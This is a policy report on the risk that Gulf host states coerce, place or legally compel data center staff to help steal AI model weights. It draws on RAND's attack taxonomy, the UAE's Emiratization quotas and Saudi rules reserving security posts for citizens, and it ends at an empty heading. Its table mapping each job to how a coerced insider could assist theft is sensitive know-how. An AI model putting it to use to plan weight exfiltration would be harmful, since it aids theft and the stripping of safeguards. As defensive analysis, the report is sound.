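# Coercion and Local-Hiring Pressure on Staff at AI Data Centers in the Gulf States

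## Who works at a Gulf AI data center and what they can reach

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models or run them for users. American technology companies are putting some of their largest foreign sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Qatar wants to attract the same business. The people who run these sites live under the laws of the host state, the country where the data center stands. Its government can influence who gets hired, cancel a foreigner's residence permit, stop a person from leaving the country, detain them, or put pressure on their relatives.

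A government could use those powers to make a guard or technician help it reach the AI models inside. There is no public case of a Gulf government doing this to a worker at an AI data center, so the risk has to be judged from laws, ownership and what has happened to people in other lines of work. Workers' legal exposure has little to do with their loyalty. An Emirati engineer and an American manager in the same hall are subject to the same police, though they don't have the same embassy to help them.

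An insider is anyone with authorized access to a site or its systems, whether an employee, a contractor or a vendor's technician. Britain's National Protective Security Authority advises companies on physical and personnel security. Its 2023 guidance for data center owners, *People risks for owners*, defines an insider more narrowly, as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorized purposes or intends to. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about pressure, because a technician who has just refused a demand has the same access as one who has given in. A coerced insider is one who acts against the employer because of a threat to themselves or someone close to them.

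An outsider would mostly want such a person's help getting the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. The American research organization RAND (2024) studied how attackers might steal weights and explained why they matter more than other secrets. A rival needs training data, computing power and engineering to reproduce a model from scratch, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A rival with a stolen copy needs only to know or work out the model's structure and then pay for computing, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). The thief can also strip out any restrictions or monitoring.

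A data center in Abu Dhabi can't run a model without a copy of its weights on the machines there. Customers' data passes through the same machines. An insider could also switch the machines off, but copying the weights would be harder to undo because nobody can recall a copied model.

### The sites in December 2026

The biggest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a plan for five gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles. The Emirati company G42 builds the campus and operates it with American firms. The first large piece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as the first foreign deployment of the company's Stargate infrastructure program.

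By early December 2026, Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, had completed the two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The buildings are now entering commissioning, the testing period before customers' work moves in, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in the small emirate of Ajman, as Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, had expected the two Abu Dhabi buildings to be running by December 1, with computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the project is slightly behind that estimate. Epoch projects that the campus will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028.

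The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired on Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock (2026) reports in *From missiles to malware* that all three went offline, with outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Atalan writes in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that a strike in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again. He adds that AWS had designed its physical security mainly to keep intruders out, which does not protect against drones. Also in April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate UAE site.

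The Iranian attacks may change the layout of the campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) cites six anonymous people who said the plans were being quietly revised. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground construction, and even mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the revision, saying that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review. The first phase is going ahead in Abu Dhabi regardless.

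If the sources are right, staffing will change too. A single fenced campus can share a guard force, a badge office and a pool of night-shift specialists, while a dozen scattered sites each need their own, or need people who travel between them with access to several. Reuters' sources did not discuss staffing, but this suggests there would be more posts to fill and less supervision for each. Three of them said the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. If the armed forces operate this equipment, state personnel will routinely work on or right beside the sites.

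The main company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain is aiming for about 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Atalan, but its current capacity is much smaller. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Amazon has committed 50 megawatts for Humain by 2028, and Amazon's own Saudi cloud region is due to open in December 2026, as Rijo reported in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (2026). In October Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

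Humain's funding is still uncertain. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and is looking for billions in outside capital, and Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warns that finding customers could be hard. Humain says the war has not delayed it, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. The article also reports that state-backed firms kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

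Qatar's sovereign wealth fund backs the country's AI company, Qai, which has formed a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Atalan, who reports this, gives no site or capacity, so for now Qatar's laws are more relevant to this report than its data centers.

### Who owns, builds, operates and guards them

A worker at one of these sites may handle an American company's equipment in an Emirati company's building and be paid by a third company. Which company is the employer matters a great deal when a government makes demands.

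Khazna runs 30 data centers in the UAE and is backed by G42, with the investment firms MGX and Silver Lake as minority shareholders, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects* puts its share of the national market at 73%. American cloud companies therefore have a hard time avoiding it. Khazna was to deliver the 200 megawatts of new capacity that Microsoft announced in the country, according to LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*.

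Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs G42, the company above Khazna. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, a government source, identifies him as Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and Chairman of G42. It omits that he is also the UAE's national security adviser, a title that appears in The National's *Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed named on global list* (2024). Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft’s Smith at the table* identifies him as both national security adviser and G42 chairman, and adds that he chairs ADIA, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and the conglomerate International Holding Company. Reuters goes further than the official page and describes G42 as a company he controls.

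His chairmanship is a matter of public record, and Reuters describes him as controlling the company. Microsoft, an outside investor, holds a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is on the board. None of this shows that anyone has used G42 to pressure a worker. But the chairman's government role does remove a protection that employees elsewhere take for granted. A Khazna technician pressured by a security official would naturally tell the company, but the chairman of Khazna's parent company is also the country's national security adviser.

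The companies that operate a data center may not be the ones that own it. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch announcement on the president's website, lists each partner's role: G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the computing systems, and Cisco provides connectivity and "zero-trust" security, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. The announcement doesn't mention who hires the guards, electricians or cleaners. "Operate" could mean a large American staff on site, or a small team plus remote control from abroad, with local firms doing all the physical work.

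The second arrangement would be the ordinary one. NPSA advises British owners that a data center operator often has relatively few staff of its own on site and shares the building with customers' engineers and with third-party contractors for general security, cleaning and maintenance. It also lists common problems with contractors: companies recruit them in a hurry and feel pressure to skip screening, renew their contracts for years with little or no re-screening, and move them between departments that don't know what restrictions apply to them.

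That guidance is general and British, so it doesn't show what happens at any particular Gulf site. But the pattern is probably stronger in the Gulf. Foreigners do most private-sector work in the UAE and Qatar, often through local service companies. An American firm that vets its own engineers carefully may know very little about the people its landlord's subcontractor sends.

### What each job can reach

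Staff with physical access to a data center don't always have digital access, and vice versa. A guard may be able to open every door in the building without being able to log in to any of its systems. A system administrator may control thousands of machines without ever having visited the country, and a Gulf government can threaten someone working in Abu Dhabi much more easily than someone working from Texas. The table describes how large data centers usually divide the work, though individual sites will differ.

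| Role | What the person can touch, see or change | How a coerced person could help an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Doors, badges, visitor records, camera screens | Admit someone, look away, or describe routines |
| Electrician or cooling mechanic | Power and cooling equipment and its controls, often in rooms close to the servers | Cause an outage, carry something in, or provide a reason for a "repair" visit |
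| Hardware technician | Servers, chips, drives and cables, including faulty parts on their way out | Divert a part or tamper with a machine |
| Network engineer | Connections between machines and to the outside; traffic patterns, though seldom readable content | Weaken a barrier or explain the layout |
| System administrator | Accounts, software and settings on many machines, sometimes stored files | Grant access or copy data under cover of routine work |
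| Security analyst | Alarms, activity logs, investigations | Dismiss a warning, or reveal what the defenders have noticed |
| Manager | Hiring, shift rosters, choice of vendors, exceptions to the rules | Approve a person, a company or an exception |

The administrator is not the only person in that table who poses a risk. The real break-ins RAND collected for its study repeatedly involved people with low-level jobs, or people pretending to have them. At the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as night cleaners fitted computers with keystroke recorders in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, a mechanic allegedly plugged in the USB device that carried the attack.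 Yahoo News, RAND's source for that story, reported that the planners set up several front companies just to get him into the facility.

Still, none of those people stole a frontier AI model. The weights of such a model run to terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because copying that much data is easier to notice or block. Encryption may also leave a stolen drive unreadable. A coerced guard or electrician would more plausibly help with one step of a theft while someone else did the technical work. RAND likewise scored an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief get closer to the weights, even if it fell well short of obtaining them.

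Managers deserve more attention than they usually get, because a coerced manager can authorize an outsider's presence even with little or no technical access. The guard who checks the outsider's badge and the analyst who reads the log will then see nothing wrong.

### RAND's list and the four routes to a worker

Discussions of how someone might steal an AI model usually start from RAND's study. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two insider-threat specialists, and identified 38 types of attack in nine categories. They included an attack if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

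Most of the categories concern computers: running unauthorized code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them altogether, and attacks specific to AI systems. Another covers eavesdropping and ways into isolated networks. The last three are directly relevant to site staff: unauthorized physical access, attacks through suppliers, and "human intelligence", RAND's heading for attacks that work by influencing people. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible the human attacks were, but agreed that insiders are a serious source of risk and deserve serious effort.

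RAND lists five human intelligence methods, which reduce to four routes for a Gulf site. It helps to distinguish them because a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

**Placing a person.** A government can arrange for someone who already works with it to get the job. RAND considers this expensive and slow for a foreign service, which has to train candidates long in advance, but very reliable once it succeeds. Marcus Klingberg, for example, rose to deputy head of Israel's biological research institute while passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A host state has an advantage because it can write hiring rules that favor some applicants. Unlike a coerced insider, the placed worker has not been threatened, so support for employees under pressure doesn't address this risk, but good screening might.

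A state can recruit staff by paying them or by persuading them. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba because she opposed US policy in Central America. Recruits may not know what they are doing; RAND gives the example of a payment to "try out" a new product. Any state with a budget can recruit people this way anywhere, so a Gulf state gains little extra advantage from having the data center on its own soil.

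**Threats** are the route that produces a coerced insider, and the one where a host state has the greatest advantage. RAND describes threats of physical, legal or financial harm to the target or to their friends and family, and notes that a state can jail people. It cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An adversary can also create leverage by getting someone to do a small forbidden favor and then threatening to expose it.

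RAND stresses that recruiters can pretend to be anybody, which protects them if the target goes to the authorities. But a threat to cancel a residence permit works only if the target believes it comes from the government, so the state has to at least partly reveal its role to someone who may later go home and talk about it. This risk rises with the target's prominence and is probably lowest for a subcontracted electrician with debts and no access to a journalist.

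**Using legal orders on the employer.** An authority orders the company to open a room, hand over records or admit an inspector, and the worker does what the supervisor asks without ever being recruited. Such an order may be lawful. RAND's closest entries are leverage over an organization and access that the organization's own leaders approve. Its example of the second is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic under court authorization. A large American company has lawyers who can contest an order, and it can ask its home government for help. If the order goes to the landlord or the guard company instead, the American tenant might never hear about it.

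In practice, these routes overlap. A legal order to a manager can carry an unspoken threat, and once a worker accepts a bribe, whoever paid it can use it to blackmail them.

### The warning about host states

RAND graded each attack from 1 to 5 for how likely an attacker of a given strength is to succeed, and based its recommended security levels on those grades. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations, organizations will have a "significantly harder time securing their weights" than the discussion implies, a caveat that matters a great deal in the Gulf.

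This is because the grades reflect whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the drawbacks and risk, as well as whether the attack is technically possible. A foreign service that sends people into a data center has to worry about arrest, investigators tracing the operation back to it, and retaliation, whereas a host state's own police would make any arrest. RAND mentions that states often get into travelers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and the host state runs the airport. RAND also describes the military seizure of a facility as having enormous drawbacks for an attacker. Its foreign example is the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, but the only seizure of data centers it cites was by Myanmar's own army, which sent soldiers into data centers nationwide on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

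RAND does not quantify how much the caveat should shift an estimate, and it names no country. The caveat covers organizations *based* in such states, which includes Khazna and Humain. It applies to OpenAI and Oracle only by extension, since they are American companies with people and equipment in the Gulf. Extending it to on-site staff seems fair, because they are just as easy to detain whoever employs them. The case for extending it to a whole company is weaker, because the company can keep its most sensitive functions elsewhere.

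Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened in Abu Dhabi, though these accounts are hardly evidence that something has.

Self-interest gives the UAE a reason not to steal American models. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, according to The Straits Times. Getting caught stealing a model would put that deal at risk. This is a strong argument against a crude operation, but a weaker one against a quiet request to a single technician, which officials could later blame on an overzealous subordinate. The formal commitments don't solve this problem. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus, it described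 stringent measures against diversion of the technology and "Know-Your-Customer" checks on who may use the computing power. Those checks apply to the companies that rent the machines, so they don't cover technicians.

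## The UAE's hiring quota for its citizens

Emiratization is the UAE's policy of raising the number of citizens in private-sector jobs. Its core is a localization quota, a legal duty to fill a share of jobs, or certain posts, with the host state's citizens. The quota has an economic purpose, which Shang, in *UAE Emiratization 2026*, describes as relying less on foreign workers. But it might also affect who works near a data center's servers. A government that wants to place its own person in a data center can do so more easily if it also writes the country's hiring rules.

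### How the quota works

*Ministerial Resolution No. (279) of 2022* (2022), issued by the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE), sets the basic rule. It covers companies registered with the ministry that have more than 50 workers, though the ministry now states the threshold as 50 or more. Each company must raise the share of Emiratis in its skilled workforce by two percentage points a year until it reaches 10% in 2026. The ministry at first collected payments for shortfalls once a year, but it now checks every six months. On October 30, the Emirati daily Emarat Al Youm (2026) carried a ministry reminder giving companies until December 31 to add the second of this year's two points.

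According to the law firm Hadef & Partners, a skilled worker has a job in the top five levels of an international classification of occupations, a certificate beyond secondary school, and a salary of at least AED 4,000 a month (about $1,090). At a data center, managers, network engineers, system administrators, hardware technicians, accountants and HR staff would normally qualify. Electricians and cooling mechanics generally wouldn't, because the classification puts craft workers below those five levels.

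Smaller companies have a simpler quota under MoHRE's *Ministerial Resolution No. (455) of 2023* (2023), which required selected firms with 20 to 49 employees to hire one Emirati in 2024 and another in 2025. The rule covers 14 sectors, including activities that closely match the work of data center suppliers, such as data processing and web hosting, computer facilities management, IT infrastructure setup, and electrical installation. A 30-person cabling contractor could therefore need two Emiratis on its payroll even if its only customer is an American cloud company.

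A company that falls short pays the ministry a monthly "contribution" for each missing Emirati. Some published figures for 2026 put this at AED 9,000 a month and others at AED 10,000. Both are real, but they apply to different targets. Ata, in *Dh108,000 fine per unfilled job*, reports a charge of AED 108,000 for each citizen a company failed to hire in 2025, which works out at 9,000 a month. For the 2026 target the ministry announced AED 10,000 a month, or 120,000 a year, starting on July 1. Two outlets carried that statement, in Sharjah24's *MoHRE sets 30 June Emiratisation deadline for private sector* (2026) and Emirates 24/7's *MoHRE confirms 30 June deadline for private sector Emiratisation targets*. The higher figure also fits the 2022 resolution, which started the charge at AED 6,000 and added 1,000 each year:

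| Target the company missed | Payment per missing Emirati, monthly | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AED 6,000 | AED 72,000 |
| 2023 | AED 7,000 | AED 84,000 |
| 2024 | AED 8,000 | AED 96,000 |
| 2025 | AED 9,000 | AED 108,000 |
| 2026 | AED 10,000 | AED 120,000 |

Refusing to pay is much worse for a company than paying. Under the 2022 resolution, the ministry may stop issuing and renewing the company's work permits the day after the payment falls due. Two months later, the freeze spreads to other companies that belong entirely to the same owner. A data center with a mostly foreign staff couldn't operate for long without new or renewed permits. The company can appeal to a committee inside the same ministry.

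Some employers fake compliance by putting a citizen on the payroll who does no real work, which can be cheaper than leaving the post empty. MoHRE (2025) set the minimum wage for Emiratis in the private sector at AED 6,000 a month from January 2026, so the lowest-paid citizen costs AED 72,000 a year in wages, while an empty post costs AED 120,000. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision of 2025 Regarding Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) sets fines of AED 20,000 to 100,000 per case for false documents meant to evade the quota. The National's *UAE detects 377 fake Emiratisation cases at 266 private companies* (2026) covers only the first half of this year. MoHRE had already flagged about 2,200 companies for violations between mid-2022 and April 2025.

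Employers must also give Emirati staff a suitable workplace, the necessary tools and enough training to do the job, according to the UAE Government's online overview of the rules. To meet its quota legally, an operator worried about security must therefore give citizens real jobs rather than pay them to stay at home. None of these general rules require the jobs to be in the server hall.

### A company with 200 skilled staff

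A mainland data center operator with 200 skilled employees would need 20 Emiratis, or 10 percent, by the end of December 2026.

The resolution also expresses the quota as one citizen for every 50 skilled workers, for each year of implementation. Afridi & Angell's *Deadline for Emiratisation in private sector approaches* (2022) explains that the ratio rises from one in 50 to five in 50. At five in 50, an employer with 200 skilled workers again needs 20 Emiratis. Part of a group of 50 counts as a whole one, so on a literal reading a 201st skilled employee would raise the requirement to 25.

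If the company has only 15 Emiratis, it is five short, which would cost 5 × 120,000 = AED 600,000 (about $163,000) over a full year. The June target was 9%, or 18 people, so the company would have started paying for three missing hires in July and for all five only after missing the December deadline.

Hiring no Emiratis would cost AED 2.4 million a year, roughly $650,000, which is very little for a company running an AI data center. An operator that considered the quota a serious security problem could pay this, at least for a while. But after two consecutive years below target, MoHRE would downgrade it to Category 3 in its classification of employers. The operator would also give up any chance of the rewards for exceptional performers, which MoHRE lists as discounts of up to 80% on its fees and priority in government procurement, and it would be openly defying a national policy in a country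 whose goodwill it needs. According to Dubai Eye's *Emiratis working in UAE private sector exceeds 190,000 in 2026* (2026), 95% of the companies under the quota met their targets for the first half of the year.

### Whether the Abu Dhabi campus falls under it

The worked example assumes a mainland company because the quota doesn't bind companies in free zones, special business districts with their own licensing authorities. The National (2024) reported that these companies were exempt, though the government encouraged them to take part. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the rules apply only to companies registered with MoHRE. Shang's 2026 guide says free-zone companies are still outside the mandatory quota "for now".

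It is unclear whether this exempts the firms at the UAE–US AI Campus, because public descriptions of the project don't specify which local company will employ the staff or where it is registered. *Recent clarifications on Emiratisation compliance and quota calculations* (Mustafa, 2025) explains that MoHRE calculates the quota separately for each establishment, even when affiliated companies transfer employees between them. Khazna, the local entities of OpenAI and Oracle, and the guard company could therefore each be subject to the quota or exempt from it.

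A service contractor with customers across Abu Dhabi is probably the company most likely to be registered on the mainland. The quota might then apply to the company that supplies the cleaners but not to the one that runs the servers.

Even if a licensing technicality exempted G42 from the quota, the company would probably still hire Emiratis, because doing so is a national priority and its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

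It is harder to establish how many citizens work in the country's data centers. Dubai Eye, citing the ministry, reports that more than 190,000 Emiratis work in the private sector across nearly 32,000 companies, or about six per company, but those totals don't separate out data centers. Khazna, Microsoft and Amazon could resolve this by publishing how many Emiratis have unescorted access, meaning permission to enter the secure parts of a site alone, but no such figure appears to be public. Training programs and job advertisements can show that a company wants Emirati applicants, but not what access they get once hired.

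### After December 2026

The 10% target is due at the end of this month, and the government doesn't appear to have announced a general target for 2027. The official schedule of rising payments also ends in 2026. The wider policy will clearly continue, since in April the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2026) announced that Nafis, the state program that matches Emirati job seekers with private employers and subsidizes wages, had been extended until 2040. The announcement contained no new quota.

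A recent change in health care is more relevant to data centers. On June 16, the ministry told private health companies to split their existing 2% annual target equally between specialized health care roles and other skilled positions, according to EY's *UAE updates Emiratization requirements for private health care sector* (2026). Specialized roles include doctors and nurses, according to Ahmed's *UAE mandates more Emiratis in healthcare roles*. Before the change, a hospital could in principle have met its whole target with receptionists and accountants.

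If the ministry did the same for data centers, two of the four Emiratis that a 200-person operator adds each year would have to take technical posts. The ministry has not announced such a rule, but Shang lists more sector-specific quotas among the possible developments after 2026, and the health rule shows that the ministry can add one without replacing the general quota.

### Does hiring citizens raise the insider risk?

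An employer that has to hire an Emirati has fewer candidates to choose from. This hardly matters when the job is for an accountant, but there might be only a handful of candidates for a network engineer with experience of large AI clusters. The ministry urges companies to advertise their vacancies on Nafis and contact candidates there, so a state platform holds information about both openings and applicants. A security service that wanted to place someone could learn what a company needed and prepare a suitable person. The quota would also provide a steady supply of openings.

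There is no public evidence that an Emirati agency has used Nafis this way, and employers can still reject any particular candidate. The state would gain the most from this at an American company on the mainland that would otherwise have recruited everyone from abroad. It would gain almost nothing at Khazna, because the government has so much influence over the parent company that it hardly needs a quota to get someone appointed.

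Vetting Emirati applicants is also a problem, because a foreign company has to rely largely on local records, including criminal records held by the government whose influence it is worried about. The check may reveal a fraud conviction, but it won't reveal a relationship that the security services want to hide. Hiring expatriates doesn't solve this. An Indian technician who has spent 15 years in Dubai also has a local past, and a proper check on him needs records from two countries.

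When an Emirati employee resigns, Mustafa writes, the company has two months to find a replacement before it must pay for the shortfall. That's not long to recruit and screen a system administrator, but the replacement doesn't have to take the same post. Emiratis on temporary contracts also count if they have a valid work permit and a registered pension. A company could hire someone for its finance office within two months and take as long as it needed to recruit and screen the administrator.

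The difference between citizens and foreigners matters most after a refusal. A foreign engineer who turns down a demand and gets home has escaped most of what the host state can do. An Emirati who turns it down probably still has a home and relatives in the country, and depends on its government for a passport. No foreign embassy will take up the case. Part of the person's income may come from Nafis, and the Cabinet's penalties for abusing the program include suspending support. The penalty is meant for fraud, but it means the state already has a payment it can stop.

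Emirati employees must also tell the ministry if their employer breaks the Emiratization rules. This is an ordinary labor rule and not a sign of spying, but it makes it normal for employees to discuss their company's internal affairs with officials. That could provide cover for a conversation about something else.

These concerns about hiring citizens are weaker because the usual alternative is a foreigner, whose right to live in the UAE depends on a permit that the same government can cancel. Even after meeting its quota in full, the 200-person operator has 180 other skilled employees, most of them presumably foreign, so an official could find many people to threaten with or without Emiratization.

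Another objection is that insiders often act for reasons unrelated to citizenship. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, wanted money. Vitek Boden, a former employee of a contractor, hijacked the sewage controls of an Australian district in 2000 after its council refused to hire him. A company that watched only its Emirati staff would miss people like these.

But the motives in famous spy cases like Ames's are weak evidence of how often coercion would work in Abu Dhabi or elsewhere in the Gulf. Moscow had no police power in Virginia, so it had to pay him. A host state can threaten people, and those who give in have good reason to keep quiet about it.

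The quota probably adds a little to the risk that a state places someone on the staff, and hardly anything to the risk that it threatens an employee. The size of the first effect depends mostly on which jobs the company gives its Emirati employees. Keeping all of them in offices far from the machines would be an easy precaution, but it would create two problems. An engineer who is hired to meet the quota and then kept out of real engineering has a legitimate grievance. And if expatriates hold every technical post, the state still has power over the technical staff because it can expel them, although they can leave its reach and Emiratis can't.

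Limiting what any one person can do, regardless of nationality, would avoid both problems. The operator needs to control who gets which post to do this. The UAE's general quota lets the operator keep that control, while Saudi Arabia restricts it by reserving security posts for Saudi citizens.

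## Saudi rules that reserve security posts for citizens

Saudi Arabia has a general hiring quota much like the UAE's, but it also reserves some jobs for citizens outright. At a data center, these include monitoring the computers for intruders. The strictest rule for cloud companies is in the *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024), a set of binding standards from the National Cybersecurity Authority, the government's cybersecurity regulator. Control 1-4-P-1-1 requires a provider to fill the cybersecurity posts in its Saudi data centers with "qualified and suitable Saudi nationals". Because the rule applies to particular posts and sets no percentage, a company can't satisfy it by hiring Saudis for its finance office.

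The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Guide to Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) gives two examples of jobs reserved for citizens, the cloud security engineer and the "Cybersecurity Monitoring Team". Ordinary cloud engineers and system administrators can be foreigners. But control 1-4-P-1-2 requires the provider to vet everyone in the Kingdom who has access to its cloud systems, whatever their nationality, and to repeat the check periodically. The definition of those systems includes the data center's infrastructure, networks, hardware, operating systems and applications, so the requirement covers hardware technicians and might cover electricians.

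The guide's list of people to vet includes the "Key Vault Security Engineer", who looks after encryption keys. The guide doesn't give this job as an example of a reserved post, but it very likely counts as cybersecurity, and a cautious provider would give it to a Saudi. An outsider would value this person's help more than almost anyone else's, because the encrypted weights on a stolen drive are useless without the key.

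### Which data centers the rules cover

The Cloud Controls bind a provider only if it serves a government body, a company that belongs to one, or a private company that owns, operates or hosts critical national infrastructure. They do not cover, for example, a provider whose customers are all non-Saudi entities outside the Kingdom, so a site that served only foreign AI firms would be exempt. A building where a single AI company trains its own models might not count as a cloud service, because the controls define a provider as someone who offers cloud computing to the public.

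This would change if the provider had even one government customer. The provider must isolate the cloud it runs for government and critical infrastructure from the one it runs for everyone else, but the staffing rule covers its Saudi data centers without distinguishing between the two. If an American AI company rented machines in the same building as a ministry's, even in a separate hall, every security analyst in the building could have to be Saudi. Amazon will presumably want government customers for its Saudi cloud region, which is due to open this month.

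A version of the staffing rule applies even to public data. Annex A of the Cloud Controls makes the rule itself optional for public data and mandatory for data that the state classifies as confidential, secret or top secret. But the annex also makes another set of standards mandatory at all four levels, and those standards contain a broader version of the rule.

The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Essential Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) sets minimum requirements for government agencies, their affiliated companies, and private operators of critical infrastructure. Control 1-2-2 requires them to fill all cybersecurity positions with full-time, qualified Saudi professionals. The 2018 version reserved only the head of the department and its supervisory and critical posts, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia's Essential Cybersecurity Controls 2024 (ECC-2)* (2025) summarizes as "senior positions".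 The 2024 requirement also covers contractors, because the authority expects companies to include them in their lists of security staff.

Taken literally, "all" would include Amazon's security staff in the United States once Amazon had a Saudi government customer, because the Cloud Controls extend the Essential Controls to any provider they cover. The agency can hardly expect that. The cloud rule is limited to data centers within the Kingdom, which suggests that the agency means local staff, but neither text is explicit on this point.

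A site can also fall under the rules because of who owns it. Humain is state-owned, which probably makes it an affiliated company under the Essential Controls no matter who rents its machines. If so, its unnamed American customer is renting from a company that must staff its whole security department with Saudis.

A privately owned site with only foreign customers would instead come under newer rules, the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Non-CNI Private Sector Entities Cybersecurity Controls* (2025), which cover private companies that don't run critical infrastructure. The agency adopted them on December 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Authority adopted Non-CNI Private Sector Entities Cybersecurity Controls*. Companies with more than 250 full-time employees or more than SAR 200 million (about $53 million) in annual revenue must give the top cybersecurity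 job, and the supervisory and sensitive posts under it, to citizens. For smaller companies, this is only a recommendation. An AI data center could exceed the revenue threshold with a few dozen employees.

| Rules | Companies they bind | Posts reserved for Saudis |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Controls | Cloud providers with government or critical-infrastructure customers | Cybersecurity posts in data centers in the Kingdom |
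| Essential Controls | Government bodies and their companies, critical-infrastructure operators, and the cloud providers above | All cybersecurity posts |
| Private-sector controls | Other private companies, if large | Head of cybersecurity, supervisory and sensitive posts |

It is unclear exactly when the private-sector rules start to bind a company. The Arabic text applies them to companies that the agency has notified. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia cybersecurity controls for private entities*, written when the agency had not publicly confirmed any individual notices, treats this wording as a reserve power for borderline cases and advises companies above the thresholds not to wait for a notice. A company that has not been notified has grounds to argue that the rules do not yet bind it, because the text ties both its general scope and the duties of large companies to notification. But relying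 on that argument would be risky for a foreign operator that needs the regulator's goodwill.

A site that serves only foreign AI firms is not subject to the strictest rule but probably falls under a milder one. How much milder depends on which posts count as "sensitive", and the control doesn't list them. Its wording closely follows the 2018 rule for government bodies, which the agency later widened to cover every post. The agency could widen this rule too, and the private-sector text already lets it impose extra controls on a company when it sees a need.

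### Engineers, buyers and guards

The rules on security posts apply in addition to the ordinary Saudization rules. Under the Nitaqat system, the labor ministry sorts private companies into colored bands by the share of Saudis they employ, adjusted for industry and size. A company in the lowest band can't get visas for new foreign workers or renew the permits of those it has. Separate quotas apply to particular professions. Since June 30, 2026, companies with at least five workers in a list of 46 engineering professions have had to fill 30% of those posts with Saudis. The quota for procurement posts is 70%.

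A site with 40 engineers in the listed professions, 10 procurement staff and 12 security analysts would need 12 Saudi engineers (30% of 40) and 7 Saudi procurement staff (70% of 10). If it has a government customer, all 12 analysts must be Saudi as well, which brings the total to 31 of 62 people, or half. If it is privately owned and has only foreign customers, the only people on the security team who must be Saudi are the head of security, perhaps three shift supervisors, and anyone else in a sensitive post, so the minimum total would be about 23.

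The engineering quota is the largest of the three by headcount, or tied with the analyst quota, yet it leaves the operator the most freedom. The manager decides which 12 of the 40 posts go to Saudis, so the Saudi engineers could work on the cooling plant, in the server hall or in a design office.

Procurement deserves more attention than it gets. Buyers choose the companies that supply replacement parts and send repair crews. Front companies are an established way into a guarded facility, and the Stuxnet planners reportedly used them. Seven of the ten buyers are Saudi, so the operator can't reduce the risk much by moving people between posts, but it can require someone outside the country to approve each new supplier.

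Private security guard has long been on the labor ministry's list of jobs open only to Saudis, so it makes little difference in practice whether guards also count as cybersecurity staff. They don't obviously count, because the cybersecurity rules cover physical security as a subject but define cybersecurity as the protection of networks, systems and data.

### Who watches the watchers

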